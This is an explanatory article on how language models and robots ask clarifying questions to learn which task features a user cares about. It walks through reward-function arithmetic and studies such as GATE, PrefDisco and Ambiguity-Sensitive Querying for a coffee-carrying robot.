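# How language models ask clarifying questions to find out which features a task depends on

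## Why a request can leave the relevant features open

A clarifying question is one that an AI system asks a user before it acts, to find out what the user wants. Researchers have studied such questions in search engines, robots and chat assistants. In many recent systems, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and write ordinary sentences) writes the question. The same model may then use the answer to predict what the user would choose in cases that never came up. This research is part of the study of preference elicitation, which means using questions or examples to find out what someone wants.

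Clarifying questions are useful because requests are short. People name the goal and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. Even people who know exactly what to ask for leave things out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and did so in full only 34% of the time.

### A cup of coffee

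A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table that has a laptop on it and a person sitting beside it. Four aspects of the movement may matter: how upright the cup stays, its height above the table, its distance from the laptop and its distance from the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built this scene in simulation and with a real arm for *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Their user wants the cup kept upright, low, and away from the laptop and the person.

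Someone who asks a robot to "bring me the coffee" hasn't told it to keep the cup upright or away from the laptop. Showing the robot what to do may not make both requirements clear either. A person guiding the arm by hand has to control several things at once, and may concentrate on keeping the cup level while its distance from the laptop varies between runs. The robot then learns to carry the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

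In this literature, a *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation or result that may affect how good it is, such as distance to the laptop or the length of an article. A feature is *task-relevant* if it changes what this user would want done in this task. In some of their simulations, Merker and her co-authors also put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table. The robot can measure its distance to each, but the simulated user does not care about any of these distances. A relevant feature is *underspecified* if the user's instructions or demonstrations give too little information about it, as with the laptop above.

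### Scoring a path and predicting a choice

To reason about what the user wants, the robot needs a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values for a path, and w is the list of weights. A positive weight means more of the feature is better, a negative weight means less is better, and a zero weight means the feature makes no difference. The robot can measure φ, but w is unknown and contains everything the robot has to learn about the user.

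The table scores two paths for an invented user, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Weight | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Height above table | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance to laptop | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Distance to person | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Reward** | | **4.7** | **4.1** |

This user ought to prefer A. People misjudge distances and lose concentration, however, so a robot that treated each choice as infallible could rule out the truth after one slip. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a standard remedy, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. In its simplest form the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

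P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

β measures how consistently the user follows their own preferences. With a difference of 0.6, the user picks A with probability 0.65 when β = 1 and 0.95 when β = 5. When β = 0, the user picks at random, so the probability is 0.5. A similar formula covers demonstrations, assuming that the user chooses among all possible paths and favours those with higher reward.

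The robot can now use the formula to infer the user's weights from a choice. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two accounts of the user. In the first, the weights are those in the table. In the second, the laptop's weight is zero and the others are unchanged. Under the second account, path B scores higher, 3.7 against 3.3, and the user would pick A with probability 0.40, compared with 0.65 under the first. If the user picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first account to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.40), or about 62%. The updated probabilities for what the user wants, given the evidence so far, are called the *posterior*. The change from 50% to 62% suggests how little a single comparison conveys.

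The accounts to which the robot assigns probabilities make up its *hypothesis space*. We used two only for illustration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses five features of a coffee-carrying robot and lets each weight be positive, negative or zero, which gives 242 possible users, excluding the one who cares about none of the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* allows any list of weights up to a fixed overall size, so its space is continuous. In both cases, a feature missing from φ has no weight to learn, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability that the user cares about it.

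### Several features, one set of evidence

Suppose the user guides the arm twice. Both times the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table, and the user swings the cup wide around them. Compared with the straight path, the first detour adds 0.5 to both the distance to the laptop and the distance to the person, and the second adds 0.4 to both. Neither detour changes the other two features.

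At least three different users could have done this. One cares only about the laptop (weights 2 and 0), another only about the person (0 and 2), and a third cares somewhat about both (1 and 1). All three value the first detour at 1.0 and the second at 0.8. If we simplify and treat each demonstration as a choice of the detour over the straight path, the formula with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.69 for every user. The posterior over the three therefore doesn't change, and more demonstrations in which both distances rise together wouldn't change it either. A choice between a path far from the laptop (0.9) and close to the person (0.2) and one close to the laptop (0.2) and far from the person (0.9) would help distinguish them. The first user picks the path far from the laptop with probability 0.80, the second picks it with probability 0.20, and the third has no preference.

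Demonstrations can also fail to show whether the user cares about a feature. If the distance to the laptop varies widely from run to run, the user may be indifferent to it or may not have been paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature in the formula its own β, which measures the user's attention to that feature and is multiplied by the feature's weight. If attention to the laptop was zero, every possible laptop weight makes the demonstrations equally likely, and the data look the same as if the weight itself were zero. No analysis of the same demonstrations can distinguish the two cases, which is the basic argument for going back to the user.

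A request can name the relevant feature outright, but often doesn't. Hwang and colleagues consider a user who tells a robot to "stay away" without saying whether it should avoid the laptop, the table or the person. Words and demonstrated movements can sometimes clarify each other. When the researchers gave a language model the vague command, the demonstration and the shortest path for comparison, its suggested readings included the right one 76.4% of the time, though each test involved only one relevant feature and three candidate objects.

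### Task ambiguity in people and language models

The same difficulty appears when someone uses examples to specify a task to a language model. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) use the term "task ambiguity" for cases where more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples. This differs from an ambiguous input to a clear task, such as a sentence in which "her" could refer to two people.

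In the AmbiBench benchmark, the learner labels a sentence X or Y according to one feature, but every sentence has two features that could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences, one from each class, and had to label a third. Two examples were not enough to identify the feature, so the learner had to rely on the instruction. When the instruction did not name the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. Negation was an exception, which people got right every time without being told, perhaps because "may not" stands out to a human reader. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and the largest OpenAI models trained on human feedback were nearly as accurate.

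The second experiment dropped the informative instruction and supplied up to twenty examples one after another. The best model beat the human participants, but both fell well short of an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one feature and makes no mistakes afterwards. Tamkin and colleagues also taught the skill to an ordinary model. After further training on 272 ambiguous examples, it matched the best model on features that were not in that training. Training on similar examples without the ambiguity did not help.

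Newer models infer far better than those did, though the quality of the evidence still matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that two Qwen models were consistently more accurate when the examples fitted only one rule than when the same number of examples fitted several. But the gap between models and an ideal learner has narrowed. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) gave models a note about the rule an office used to sort messages, along with a few sorted messages, and asked them which of 60 rules it was. In most conditions, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning switched on got nearly as much from the note as an exact Bayesian calculation did.

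The mathematics in the same paper suggests that the problem is not solving itself. A task there is a list of five unknown weights, much like w, and the learner starts out very unsure of each (a variance of 10). For the best possible learner, a precise description of all five weights is as useful as about 106 examples, but an equally precise description of only three is as useful as 3.2. The two omitted weights keep their full variance and contribute 20 to the expected error, while the three described weights contribute 0.03. More precision about the features a user has already mentioned would therefore barely change the result.

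In the sorting task, a note that one property mattered, with no indication of which way it counted, cut the possible rules from 60 to 20. The note did not help by itself, because the remaining rules sent the same share of messages to each folder as before. It became useful only alongside examples. Similarly, knowing that the laptop matters is of little help to a robot that does not know whether the cup should go near it.

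### What a model can fill in unasked

A system that lacks information can often guess it correctly. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes a building task in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models correctly filled in incomplete instructions from context in 89% to 98% of cases when the speaker relied on them to do so.

Omitting requirements from a prompt causes more trouble in free-form work. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three applications, including a travel adviser, and left some out of each prompt. The models met an unstated requirement almost without fail in 41.1% of cases. This rate was highest for format requirements (70.7%), where most users want the same thing, and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. The models' guesses also changed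 when the prompt was reworded or the developer updated the model. Stating every requirement caused a different problem, since accuracy could fall by 19% as the list grew. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones can probably handle longer lists and may also guess more of what most people want, but they cannot infer from general knowledge how a particular user differs from most people.

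### Ways to specify a task, and what they cost

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, sort ways of specifying a task along two axes. The user can give examples or use free text, and the system can collect the specification all at once or interactively, choosing each query based on earlier answers.

| | All at once | Interactively |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | The user supplies demonstrations or labelled cases (supervised learning) | The system picks the next case for the user to judge (active learning) |
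| **Free text** | The user writes an instruction (prompting) | The system asks in words and the user answers in words |

In the two cells on the left, the user has to foresee which features will matter. A reader who reports liking tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve, and may not realise they need to say which. Active learning spares the user some of this work, but in its usual form it can only ask about cases that someone has collected beforehand. The remaining cell used to require human interviewers. Language models made it practical to automate, because they can write a question on any subject and use whatever answer the user gives. Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model writes the questions, or invents cases for the user to judge, and then predicts the user's judgements from the answers.

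More questions will usually produce better predictions, and users will not sit through an unlimited number of them. The same paper therefore states the goal as a sum to minimise, on average over users:

a × effort + b × mismatch

Effort is what the user puts into the specification, measured for instance in time spent or words typed. Mismatch is the average difference between the user's own judgements and the system's predictions of them over a range of cases. The constants a and b set the relative weights of effort and mismatch. Suppose each second of the user's time adds 1 penalty point and each percentage point of disagreement adds 2. A ten-second question that cuts disagreement from 30% to 20% adds 10 points and removes 20, so it is worth asking. If it would only cut disagreement to 27%, it would remove 6 points, and the system should proceed without asking.

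In practice, the designer has to choose a and b. Li and colleagues avoided this choice in their experiments by giving every participant five minutes and comparing how well the resulting predictions matched. The designer also has to define mismatch carefully. A plain average treats all errors of the same size alike, so carrying a cup a little too high can count as much as tipping it over the laptop. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the measure has to give them more weight, or the system will ask about the wrong features.

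## Prompting a model to interview the user

GATE needs no special training. Li and colleagues prompted the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to act first as an interviewer and then as a predictor.

### From the first question to the prediction

The interviewer's prompt has three parts. The first describes the domain. For article recommendation, it includes the goal of learning which topics the user likes to read about, and an instruction to favor breadth over depth because people have many interests. The second is the dialogue so far. The third is an instruction to write the most informative question to add to those already asked, keeping it short and free of unexplained jargon. GPT-4 returns one question and the user types an answer. The program adds both to the dialogue and sends GPT-4 the longer prompt, and this repeats until time runs out.

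Prediction uses a different prompt, which contains the finished dialogue and one new case, such as the title and description of an article. GPT-4 has to reply with the probability, between 0 and 1, that this user would want to read the article, making its best guess if it is uncertain.

The dialogue itself is the specification, with no counterpart to the list of features φ or the weights w, and GPT-4 works out afresh what the answers imply for each new case. An interview can therefore reach features that no designer listed in advance, such as satire in tennis articles. However, the system has no posterior that anyone could inspect and no record of which features are still in doubt. When prompted for the "most informative" question, GPT-4 picks one by judgement rather than calculation.

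### Three kinds of question

Li and colleagues tested three versions of the interviewer, each limited to one kind of question.

In the first version, GPT-4 invents concrete cases for the user to judge. It might describe an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine" and ask whether the user is interested. Cases like this help people who can't state a rule but know what they think of an example. They can also bring out features that the case did not contain. In the moral domain, GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had no objection, but introduced the thief's motive as a new feature by adding that stealing the bread to get back at the corporation would be a problem.

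The second version asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" Most of these are feature questions, which ask whether a particular aspect of the article matters to the user. Participants could still type any answer. When asked whether email addresses should allow subdomains and special characters, one participant accepted subdomains and the underscore but not the plus sign. Another wrote that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked political articles, which a yes or no would not have shown.

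The third version asks open questions, such as "What hobbies or activities do you enjoy in your free time", and then asks for reasons. One answer can provide a lot of information, but the user has to do more of the thinking. When a participant mentioned using Reddit to refine what they read, GPT-4 then asked which Reddit forums they visited.

Early on, the researchers also let users converse freely with the model. They dropped this version because the model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark away from the task. Limiting the model to one kind of question reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. The researchers tried the same prompts with Mixtral, an open model. After one user's answers showed a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns, even though its prompt included a request for breadth. When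 the user finally asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

### The experiment

The researchers published their plan for the experiment and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They recruited 388 people, most through the online platform Prolific, with some computer science students added for the email task. Each person used one method in one domain for up to five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what the person had supplied.

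The three domains present different difficulties. The article recommendation task had 16 test articles from newspapers and magazines. People may know what they like but struggle to express trade-offs, such as how much they prefer short articles to topical ones. The moral task had 28 scenarios about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and people may find it hard even to name the features behind their judgements. The email task had 54 strings, and the question was which looked like valid addresses. GPT-4 had to predict what the person believed, correct or not, much as a tutor might want to find out what a student already thinks.

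The study compared GATE with three other methods. In every domain, each person in one group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, which GPT-4 then used as a prompt. In the article domain, two more groups labelled real articles from a collection of 160,000. One group labelled a random selection, which is ordinary supervised learning. The other group's articles were chosen by a form of pool-based active learning, in which a program sorted the collection into 15 clusters of similar articles and drew from each in turn so that the labels would cover a wide range. The other two domains had no ready-made pool of cases to label, so neither labelling method was used there.

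| Participants by method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Labelling articles from each cluster | 31 | – | – |
| Writing a prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| GATE: generated cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| GATE: yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| GATE: open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

Questions about preferences are only useful if people differ. Li and colleagues therefore measured how evenly participants split on each test case, using entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when half say yes. The average was 0.77 bits, roughly the entropy of a 77 to 23 split. A system that always predicted the majority view would often be right, but it would still make many errors that an interview could help correct.

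### Measuring how quickly predictions improve

The basic score is p(correct), the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the answer the user chose. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no.

Suppose that before an interview, GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.5 that the user likes each of three articles, so its average p(correct) is 0.5. After the interview it gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the user likes only the first article. The correct answers now have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.63, so the interview raised p(correct) by 0.13.

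The researchers also wanted to reward methods that get there quickly. They recalculated the change in p(correct) after every minute, plotted it against time and measured the area under the curve. In this invented example, both methods end with the same improvement:

| Minutes elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
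| Method B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The area is the sum of the average improvements in each of the five minutes. For method A, these are 0.03, 0.075, 0.095, 0.10 and 0.10. Method A scores higher because a user who stopped after two minutes would already get most of the benefit.

Li and colleagues explain in the 2023 preprint that they did not include the time users spent waiting for GPT-4 to produce its next question when they timed the interactions. This makes sense for measuring how much the users' answers convey, but someone using the system would also have to wait.

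A more serious drawback is that p(correct) rewards overconfidence. If the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the user will like an article, a predictor that reports 0.7 scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that reports 1 scores 0.70. A method can therefore gain points by making GPT-4's predictions more confident, even if GPT-4 gets no better at distinguishing articles the user will like from those they won't.

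### Results in the three domains

GPT-4 made better predictions after an interview than without one, with all three kinds of question and in all three domains. The improvements were statistically significant for articles and moral scenarios, but in the email domain only the improvement from generated cases was significant.

GATE compared most favourably with other methods in the article domain, where open questions significantly outperformed written prompts and both kinds of labelling. An open answer about someone's hobbies can be relevant to most of the 16 test articles, whereas a label on one news story gives little information about the rest.

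For the moral scenarios, open questions did about as well as written prompts, and no difference between GATE and the prompts was significant. People who are asked when stealing bread is acceptable can probably think of the main considerations, such as hunger and harm to the shop, without much help.

GATE also significantly outperformed written prompts in the email domain, partly because the prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the user. This may be noise, though some participants did write down rules that they then failed to follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A model that applied the written rule literally would get that address wrong. Open questions improved predictions compared with no interview, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

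The paper shows the size of the gains in charts rather than a table, but the preprint reports how often GATE did better than written prompts. GATE had a larger area in seven of ten comparisons and a higher final score in six. Yes-or-no questions beat the prompts every time, although the differences in the moral domain were not significant.

Two other results weaken the case for GATE somewhat. After the full five minutes, the GATE methods generally still had higher p(correct) than their competitors, but the differences were not always significant. Much of GATE's advantage therefore seems to come from how early its predictions improve, before they level off. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4 gave a higher probability to a test case the user accepted than to one the user rejected. Confidence alone does not raise this score. The gains were smaller, particularly for open questions,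 and varied much more, so fewer were significant. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's poorly calibrated probabilities. It is also consistent with long, detailed answers making GPT-4 more confident as well as better informed.

### How demanding the interviews were

Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale from 1 to 7. GATE was generally rated no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. Judging cases and answering yes-or-no questions were rated the least demanding. But each person tried only one method, and the ratings aren't perfectly comparable because one group rated "writing your answer" and the others rated "interacting with the chatbot".

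Given the ratings and the accuracy results, yes-or-no questions look like a sensible default. They took little effort and were consistently more informative than a written paragraph. Open questions are worth the extra effort where tastes are broad and varied, as with articles.

Other ratings suggest that a written paragraph falls short because people don't notice what they've left out until they see examples. People who wrote one about their reading preferences rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. In the moral domain, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants in the GATE groups reported that the questions raised matters they had not considered, more so for bread and email than for articles. The questions don't seem to have shifted the judgements GPT-4 was trying to predict, since people who had been interviewed accepted the test cases about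 as often as those who had written prompts.

### How far the results can be trusted

The test sets were small because every participant had to judge every case. There were only 16 articles, for example, and a different selection might have favoured another method, however many people took part. The researchers also wrote the moral scenarios and email addresses themselves. All the participants spoke English and came from the United States. Only 19 to 31 people used each method in each domain, so the study could easily have missed modest differences.

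The people who wrote prompts had only one attempt, so they could not test their paragraph, see what GPT-4 got wrong and revise it, as people normally do. It is unclear how much this matters. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built personal filters for online content by labelling examples, writing rules or writing prompts. Prompts performed best, which suggests that GATE was compared with a strong alternative. But participants had trouble improving their filters with all three methods, so a second attempt at the paragraph might not have matched GATE's results.

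Li and colleagues checked whether their results depend on GPT-4. In the article domain, Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4, both at asking questions and at predicting from the answers. They also gave the original transcripts to a later model, GPT-4o. Open questions still significantly outperformed every competing method for articles, but fell behind in the email domain. GPT-4o was more easily misled by individual answers. One participant had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o inferred that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it. The researchers treat the answer as noise, but it need not be, because someone who doesn't require a full stop can still accept an address that has one. Short answers can be misread this way, and a follow-up question would have settled what the participant meant.

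*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tried GATE's open questions with 39 people in the United States, again with GPT-4 and a five-minute limit, and tested the predictions on 15 pairs of newspaper articles. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions improved accuracy much more than questions asking users to choose between two options. This supports part of GATE's result, but the study had no group that wrote prompts, so it does not retest GATE's main claim. Participants also made complaints that the transcripts support. One said that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said that it kept asking the same question in the same way.

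### Newer models as interviewers

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison using human users and a model from 2025 or 2026. A stronger model should ask better questions and draw more from the answers, but it should also get more out of a written paragraph, so GATE's lead could grow or shrink. Several studies test newer models as interviewers, but mostly with language models playing the users. In Li and colleagues' trials, simulated users ranked the methods much as people did for articles and email, but not for the moral scenarios.

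The largest of these tests found that prompting a model to ask questions can backfire. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, a separate project from GATE, had 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer questions in ten subjects, from mathematics to social reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about how the answer should be explained, for example with little jargon or with plenty of reassurance. The researchers compared a generic answer, an answer after the model had questioned the user, and an answer from a model that had the user's full profile. They then calculated how much of the gap the questions had closed:

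100 × (score after questions − generic score) / (score with full profile − generic score)

If the generic answer scores 3.0, the answer after questions scores 3.2 and the answer with the full profile scores 4.0, the questions have closed 20% of the gap. A negative result means the generic answer would have served the user better, which happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and subject (29%). The best combination closed 40.3% of the gap. Results also varied widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's o4-mini improved on its generic answers in all ten subjects, while its o3 did worse than generic in five.

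The models could ask up to five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average. Those that asked more tended to match the user's preferences better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved results in social reasoning and worsened them in mathematics and science. This suggests that the models were not only reluctant to ask but also had trouble using what they learned. Accuracy on the underlying problems fell from 65.2% with generic answers to 61.8% when the models were given the user's full profile and did not need to ask anything. This difficulty did not arise in GATE, because GPT-4 only had to predict participants' choices, not solve problems in a way that suited them.

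More recent models ask questions more readily, but not always well. In one shopping trial from *Beyond expert users* (2026), a simulated customer wanted a simple A-line dress with no hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asked eight questions before it checked which features the shop's catalogue listed, and 20 before it reviewed any of the dresses. The customer could answer only some of them, and several asked about pockets again. GPT-5.2 found the right dress on its last permitted turn, after detailed descriptions of actual dresses had helped the customer work out what else mattered. This is a single conversation, but Handa and colleagues' participants had complained about similar repeated questions two years earlier.

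*AcCoRD* (2026) tested models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 on shopping and travel tasks. Even the best model satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models handled underspecified requests well and had more trouble with preferences that they could not satisfy, so missing information was not the main cause of failure. The study also tested a prompt that made models reason about their uncertainty before deciding whether to ask. The prompt made little difference or lowered the score for most of the GPT and Claude models. With it, weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns before finishing the task.

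Better prompts may therefore have limited room to improve the interview. The original GATE study optimised its questions only by asking GPT-4 for informative ones. The later *TO-GATE* (2025) trains the interviewer using simulated conversations. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates which question should reduce the model's uncertainty most, and reports substantial gains over prompting alone, including when the aim is to infer a user's preferences.

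The prediction step can be improved too. Handa and colleagues had GPT-4 list ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and used a Bayesian model to track how much each one mattered to the user. Given answers to the same kind of question, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. It also outperformed the combination of GATE's open questions and GPT-4's predictions, even though its questions gave users only two options.

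## Finding the features that are in doubt

A robot can't ask about the distance to the laptop unless that distance is on its list of features, and it needs a reason to ask about that feature before the others. A language model can supply the list or shorten it. To find out which of the remaining features are in doubt, the robot needs evidence about this particular user, and the user's demonstrations already contain some of that evidence.

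### Listing and filtering features

Language models contain a lot of information about what people usually care about, so they can propose features from a task description alone, as GPT-4 did for Handa and colleagues' news articles. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) also gave the model a user's demonstration. Their robot first finds the best path under its current reward function. GPT-4o compares this path with the demonstration and names the feature most likely to explain the difference. If the user's path goes around the laptop and the robot's goes over it, the missing feature is probably the distance to the laptop. GPT-4o then writes code to measure that feature, and the robot relearns the weights in its reward function. The cycle repeats until the robot's path is close to the demonstrated one.

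In a simulated coffee-carrying task where the laptop feature was missing, the robot's paths to new destinations scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best). However, the simulation's stopping rule compared paths on the true features, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have access to.

A designer can instead write a long list of features and have the model mark each one as relevant or irrelevant. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, did this for a robot arm that could encounter 29 types of object in 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 received an instruction, which could be as vague as fetching something that can hold water, and answered yes or no for each feature. In one version, a person could then add or remove features. GPT-4's lists resembled those that people made by hand and took a fraction of the time to make.

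Merker and colleagues use a newer filter of this kind for the coffee robot. Their list has eight features: the four that matter to the simulated user, plus the distances to the apple, bowl, fork and marker. They ask GPT-5.2 about each feature separately. The prompt includes the whole list and describes a fragile ceramic cup that might slip and a person right next to the table. GPT-5.2 has to answer 1 if a typical person would expect that ignoring the feature would commonly lead to "a clearly undesirable outcome", and 0 otherwise, including when the feature's importance is unclear. The robot drops every feature marked 0 and never asks about it.

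Without a filter, the robot would probably ask about the fork, because a user who doesn't care about the fork will let the distance to it vary, and the method described below treats variation as a sign of neglect. A shorter list also makes the calculation easier, because the number of possible sets of neglected features doubles with each feature, from 16 sets for four features to 256 for eight.

But the filter applies the standards of a typical person, so it tends to remove features that matter only to this user. Someone who keeps chocolates in the bowl may want hot coffee kept away from it, and GPT-5.2 would have no information about that. The rule for unclear cases makes this worse, since a feature of unclear importance may be the one most worth asking about. Merker and colleagues made the filter less strict in their October 2026 follow-up. GPT-5.2 votes ten times on each feature, and the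 robot treats a majority for "irrelevant" as evidence that later answers can outweigh.

### Reading attention from variation

The filter leaves features that most people would consider important. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the method Merker and colleagues propose, then looks for the ones that this user's demonstrations did not cover properly. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup level will hold it at about the same angle every time, while a distance they aren't thinking about will vary from run to run.

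The formula for demonstrations expresses this through the separate attention parameter β of each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is the number of features. The higher a feature's β, the more reliably the user's demonstrations reflect its weight.

The robot can't observe β, but it can calculate each feature's variance across the demonstrations, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. Some features naturally vary more than others. For example, a change of destination may alter the distance to the person a lot but hardly affect the angle of the cup. The robot therefore has to compare each feature's variance with how much that feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't.

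Merker and her co-authors use simulation to estimate how likely a feature's observed variance is when a demonstrator attends to that feature and when they ignore it. They create one demonstrator for every possible combination of attended features, which makes 16 demonstrators for four features. Each produces 20 demonstrations, with β set to 80 for the attended features and 0 for the rest. A program repeatedly draws ten of these demonstrations at random and records the variance of each feature. For the laptop, the eight demonstrators who attended to it provide one set of variances, and the eight who ignored it provide another. The program fits a chi-squared distribution to each set, which gives the likelihood of any observed variance in that case.

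The robot then considers every possible set of neglected features. For each set, it multiplies the set's prior probability by the likelihoods of the observed variances, using the "neglected" curve for features in the set and the "attended" curve for the others. The robot asks about the set with the highest result.

### An example with invented variances

Suppose a user has given ten demonstrations of the coffee task. All the numbers in this table are invented.

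| Feature | Observed variance | Typical if attended | Typical if neglected | Likelihood if attended | Likelihood if neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Height above table | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Distance to person | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The distance to the person varied three times as much as the height, but it is less suspicious because it varies a good deal even when people attend to it.

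If all 16 sets are equally probable at the start, the robot only has to compare the products of the likelihoods:

- Laptop neglected: 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.024
- Laptop and height neglected: 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.016
- Nothing neglected: 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.003

The products for all 16 sets add up to 0.0585, so these three have probabilities of 41%, 27% and 5%. The robot picks the first set and asks only about the laptop.

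The robot loses some useful information by keeping only the best set. Adding up the probabilities of all the sets that include height gives a 40% chance that the user neglected it, yet the robot doesn't mention height. The chances are 89% for the laptop, 20% for the person and 4% for keeping the cup upright. A robot that kept these figures could ask about height next, or decide that a mistake about height would do too little harm to justify a question.

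The multiplication also assumes that the variances are independent once the robot knows which features had the user's attention. If that were true, and the starting probabilities were independent too, the robot could judge each feature separately instead of comparing sets of features. In practice, features often vary together, as Merker and her co-authors acknowledge. When the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table, a user who carefully avoids the person may also unintentionally keep a steady distance from the laptop, which would then look as if it had the user's attention. The method also treats attention as constant, although a person's attention can drift during a single movement.

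Low variance can have other causes. Merker and her co-authors point out that a demonstrator can't show how to handle an obstacle that always sits at the edge of the workspace. The distance to such an obstacle might hardly vary, and a test for high variance would then miss this gap in the demonstrations.

### Indifference or inattention

High variance can't show whether the user didn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, because zero weight and zero attention have the same effect on the demonstrations. The next table compares two invented users choosing between paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop (0.7 and 0.2).

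| | Cares, but wasn't attending | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop weight w | 2 | 0 |
| Attention β before the robot asks | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of the farther path | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention β after the robot asks | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the farther path | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Both users behave identically until the robot asks about the laptop and so draws the first user's attention to it. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two users and then saw the user choose the farther path five times in a row, the probability that this is the first user would rise to 94%.

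In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. It then assumes that the demonstrator paid little attention to the laptop and a lot to everything else in the old demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. Without these assumptions, the old demonstrations would still count as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

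The robot doesn't ask whether the laptop matters, so a user who doesn't care about it has to show that by moving the arm. Merker and her co-authors suggest a two-stage version, in which the robot would name the feature and ask whether it matters before requesting demonstrations. For now, they rely on the GPT-5.2 filter to remove features that users don't care about. This works when the user's indifference is typical, but not when a user is unusual in not minding coffee near their laptop.

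### Testing the method in simulation

Merker and her co-authors tested the method in simulation with the coffee task. Each trial began with 10 demonstrations in which the simulated user completely ignored one or two relevant features. The robot could then request up to five more demonstrations. Using what it had learned, it picked the 20 paths it rated highest in a test set it had not seen. Its score was the average true reward of those paths, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set.

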